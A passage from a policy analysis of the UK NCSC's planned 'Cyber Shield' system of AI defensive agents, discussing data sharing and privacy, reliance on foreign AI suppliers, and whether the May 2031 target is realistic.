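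The July design could avoid some of this if each agent keeps the records inside its own company and shares only the pattern it has found. In the help-desk fraud described earlier, the first company's agent could report that a new phone registered within ten minutes of a password reset is suspicious. It would not need to reveal the engineer's name or how many times the fraud had worked.

This is harder for quiet intrusions by foreign states. An analyst may recognise one only by comparing small oddities at several companies, and the agents' reports will leave out any pattern that no single agent detected. The national platform would then need more detailed records, which companies are less willing to hand over.

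Those records also contain personal information. A hospital's logs show when a nurse started work and which patients' files she opened, and the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency. The specialists whom Computer Weekly and Professional Security quoted on the July plan were mostly worried about whether the system would work, and none raised privacy. Privacy objections seem likely once the government specifies what data the agents will collect, and they would be easier to address during design than after companies have connected.

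Parliament is already considering where cyber security information may be sent. The government has proposed limiting international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government also plans to require medium and large businesses to report ransomware, which would give the state more information, but mostly after an attack.

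### Dependence on foreign AI companies

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield "sovereign" but wants to deliver it with frontier AI companies, which are mostly American or Chinese. Keast-Butler said in May that sovereignty need not mean "made in the UK". Narayan took a slightly harder line in October, saying that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

The two statements are compatible, since neither rules out foreign models. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, warned before the Budget that the country risked "becoming a vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Its members would gain from more spending on British AI. The blog post *CYBERUK 2026* argued that Jarvis's approach could exclude smaller companies and make the country more dependent on a few large firms and AI developers.

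In October, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led the government to take 32 services offline temporarily. OpenAI's technology had helped find the flaws, and NCSC staff worked with the company to contain the damage, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The cooperation worked, but Britain depended on a foreign company's help with an urgent problem in its own systems.

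A supplier could also withdraw a model, raise its price or have to follow an order from its own government. Commercial models also refuse most requests for help with hacking, so for "red" agents the NCSC would need a special version from the developer, like those the AI Security Institute gets for its tests.

Britain won't have its own equivalent of the best American models by 2031 on the money announced so far, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) called modest by global standards. A more realistic safeguard is to build the system so that operators can swap models, and to keep an open-weight model on British computers as a reserve. Nobody abroad could switch off the reserve, though it would be some months behind the best models.

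Replaceable models also make sense because AI is improving so quickly that a system tied to the best model of May 2026 would be badly out of date long before 2031.

The government is also seeking more control over suppliers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that a new clause in the Bill would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It isn't obvious how Britain would enforce this against a company that refused. Lord Holmes warned that other amendments could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. If that applied to defensive agents, every purchase could take longer.

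### Too late for the threat, too early for the pumps

The target of May 2031 looks late beside the official forecasts. The NCSC's chief executive expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), which is more than two years before the target. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Nation.Cymru, *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*). Some of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for AI, but a defence that arrives in 2031 will miss the first years of these attacks.

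The same date looks early for organisations with old equipment. Adjei doubted that they could adopt the system quickly. Michael Brunton-Spall of the Government Cyber Unit told a Lords committee that the government and public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". According to Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Horne has blamed decades of "tech on the cheap". An operator that expects a pump controller to last thirty years won't replace it early to meet the programme's five-year target.

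Each criticism is right about a different part of the system. The parts that search for flaws and sort alerts are needed soon and don't require replacing physical equipment such as pumps. The parts that change industrial equipment will take longest, and rushing them could do more damage than the attacks.

The NCSC can reasonably reply that it doesn't have to launch the whole system at once. It plans to start with government and critical sectors, in areas where new capabilities would have "the greatest and quickest impact". Project DROMOS is already useful, even though most of Cyber Shield doesn't exist. The NERV Centre could publish urgent findings well before 2031, and organisations could let agents lock office accounts under limits agreed in advance.

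The weakness in this reply is that the easiest parts to introduce early mostly add to the backlog of repairs. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI (2025) described the NCSC as doing what it can within a "limited mandate". The NCSC can tell an organisation about a dangerous server but usually can't make anyone repair it. Early versions will therefore help most where somebody is available to act on the findings, and many of the weakest organisations have nobody to do so.

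### Working backwards from May 2031

In early December 2026, just under four and a half of the five years remained. A rough schedule might allow two years to build and test a first version, one year to try it on a few working networks and 18 months to connect the other organisations. That would leave no time for another change of department or a failed trial.

AI could shorten the building stage. Coding agents can write much of the software, and newer models may solve research problems that looked difficult when the NCSC wrote its July plan. The trial is harder to speed up, because an operator may need a year to discover that an agent has blocked a connection used only once a year. Better agents also won't speed up negotiations over data, access and liability.

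For the trial to begin on this schedule, the first private operators would have to agree terms by the end of 2028. Before then, the government would need an open sandbox, a position on liability and, preferably, a second phase of funding. If it has these in time, the system running in May 2031 could consist of agents at perhaps a few hundred government bodies and large operators. The agents would act freely on office systems but need a person's approval for anything connected to a pump or a power line. Agents that safely repair industrial systems by themselves are more likely to come in the 2030s, as operators replace old equipment.
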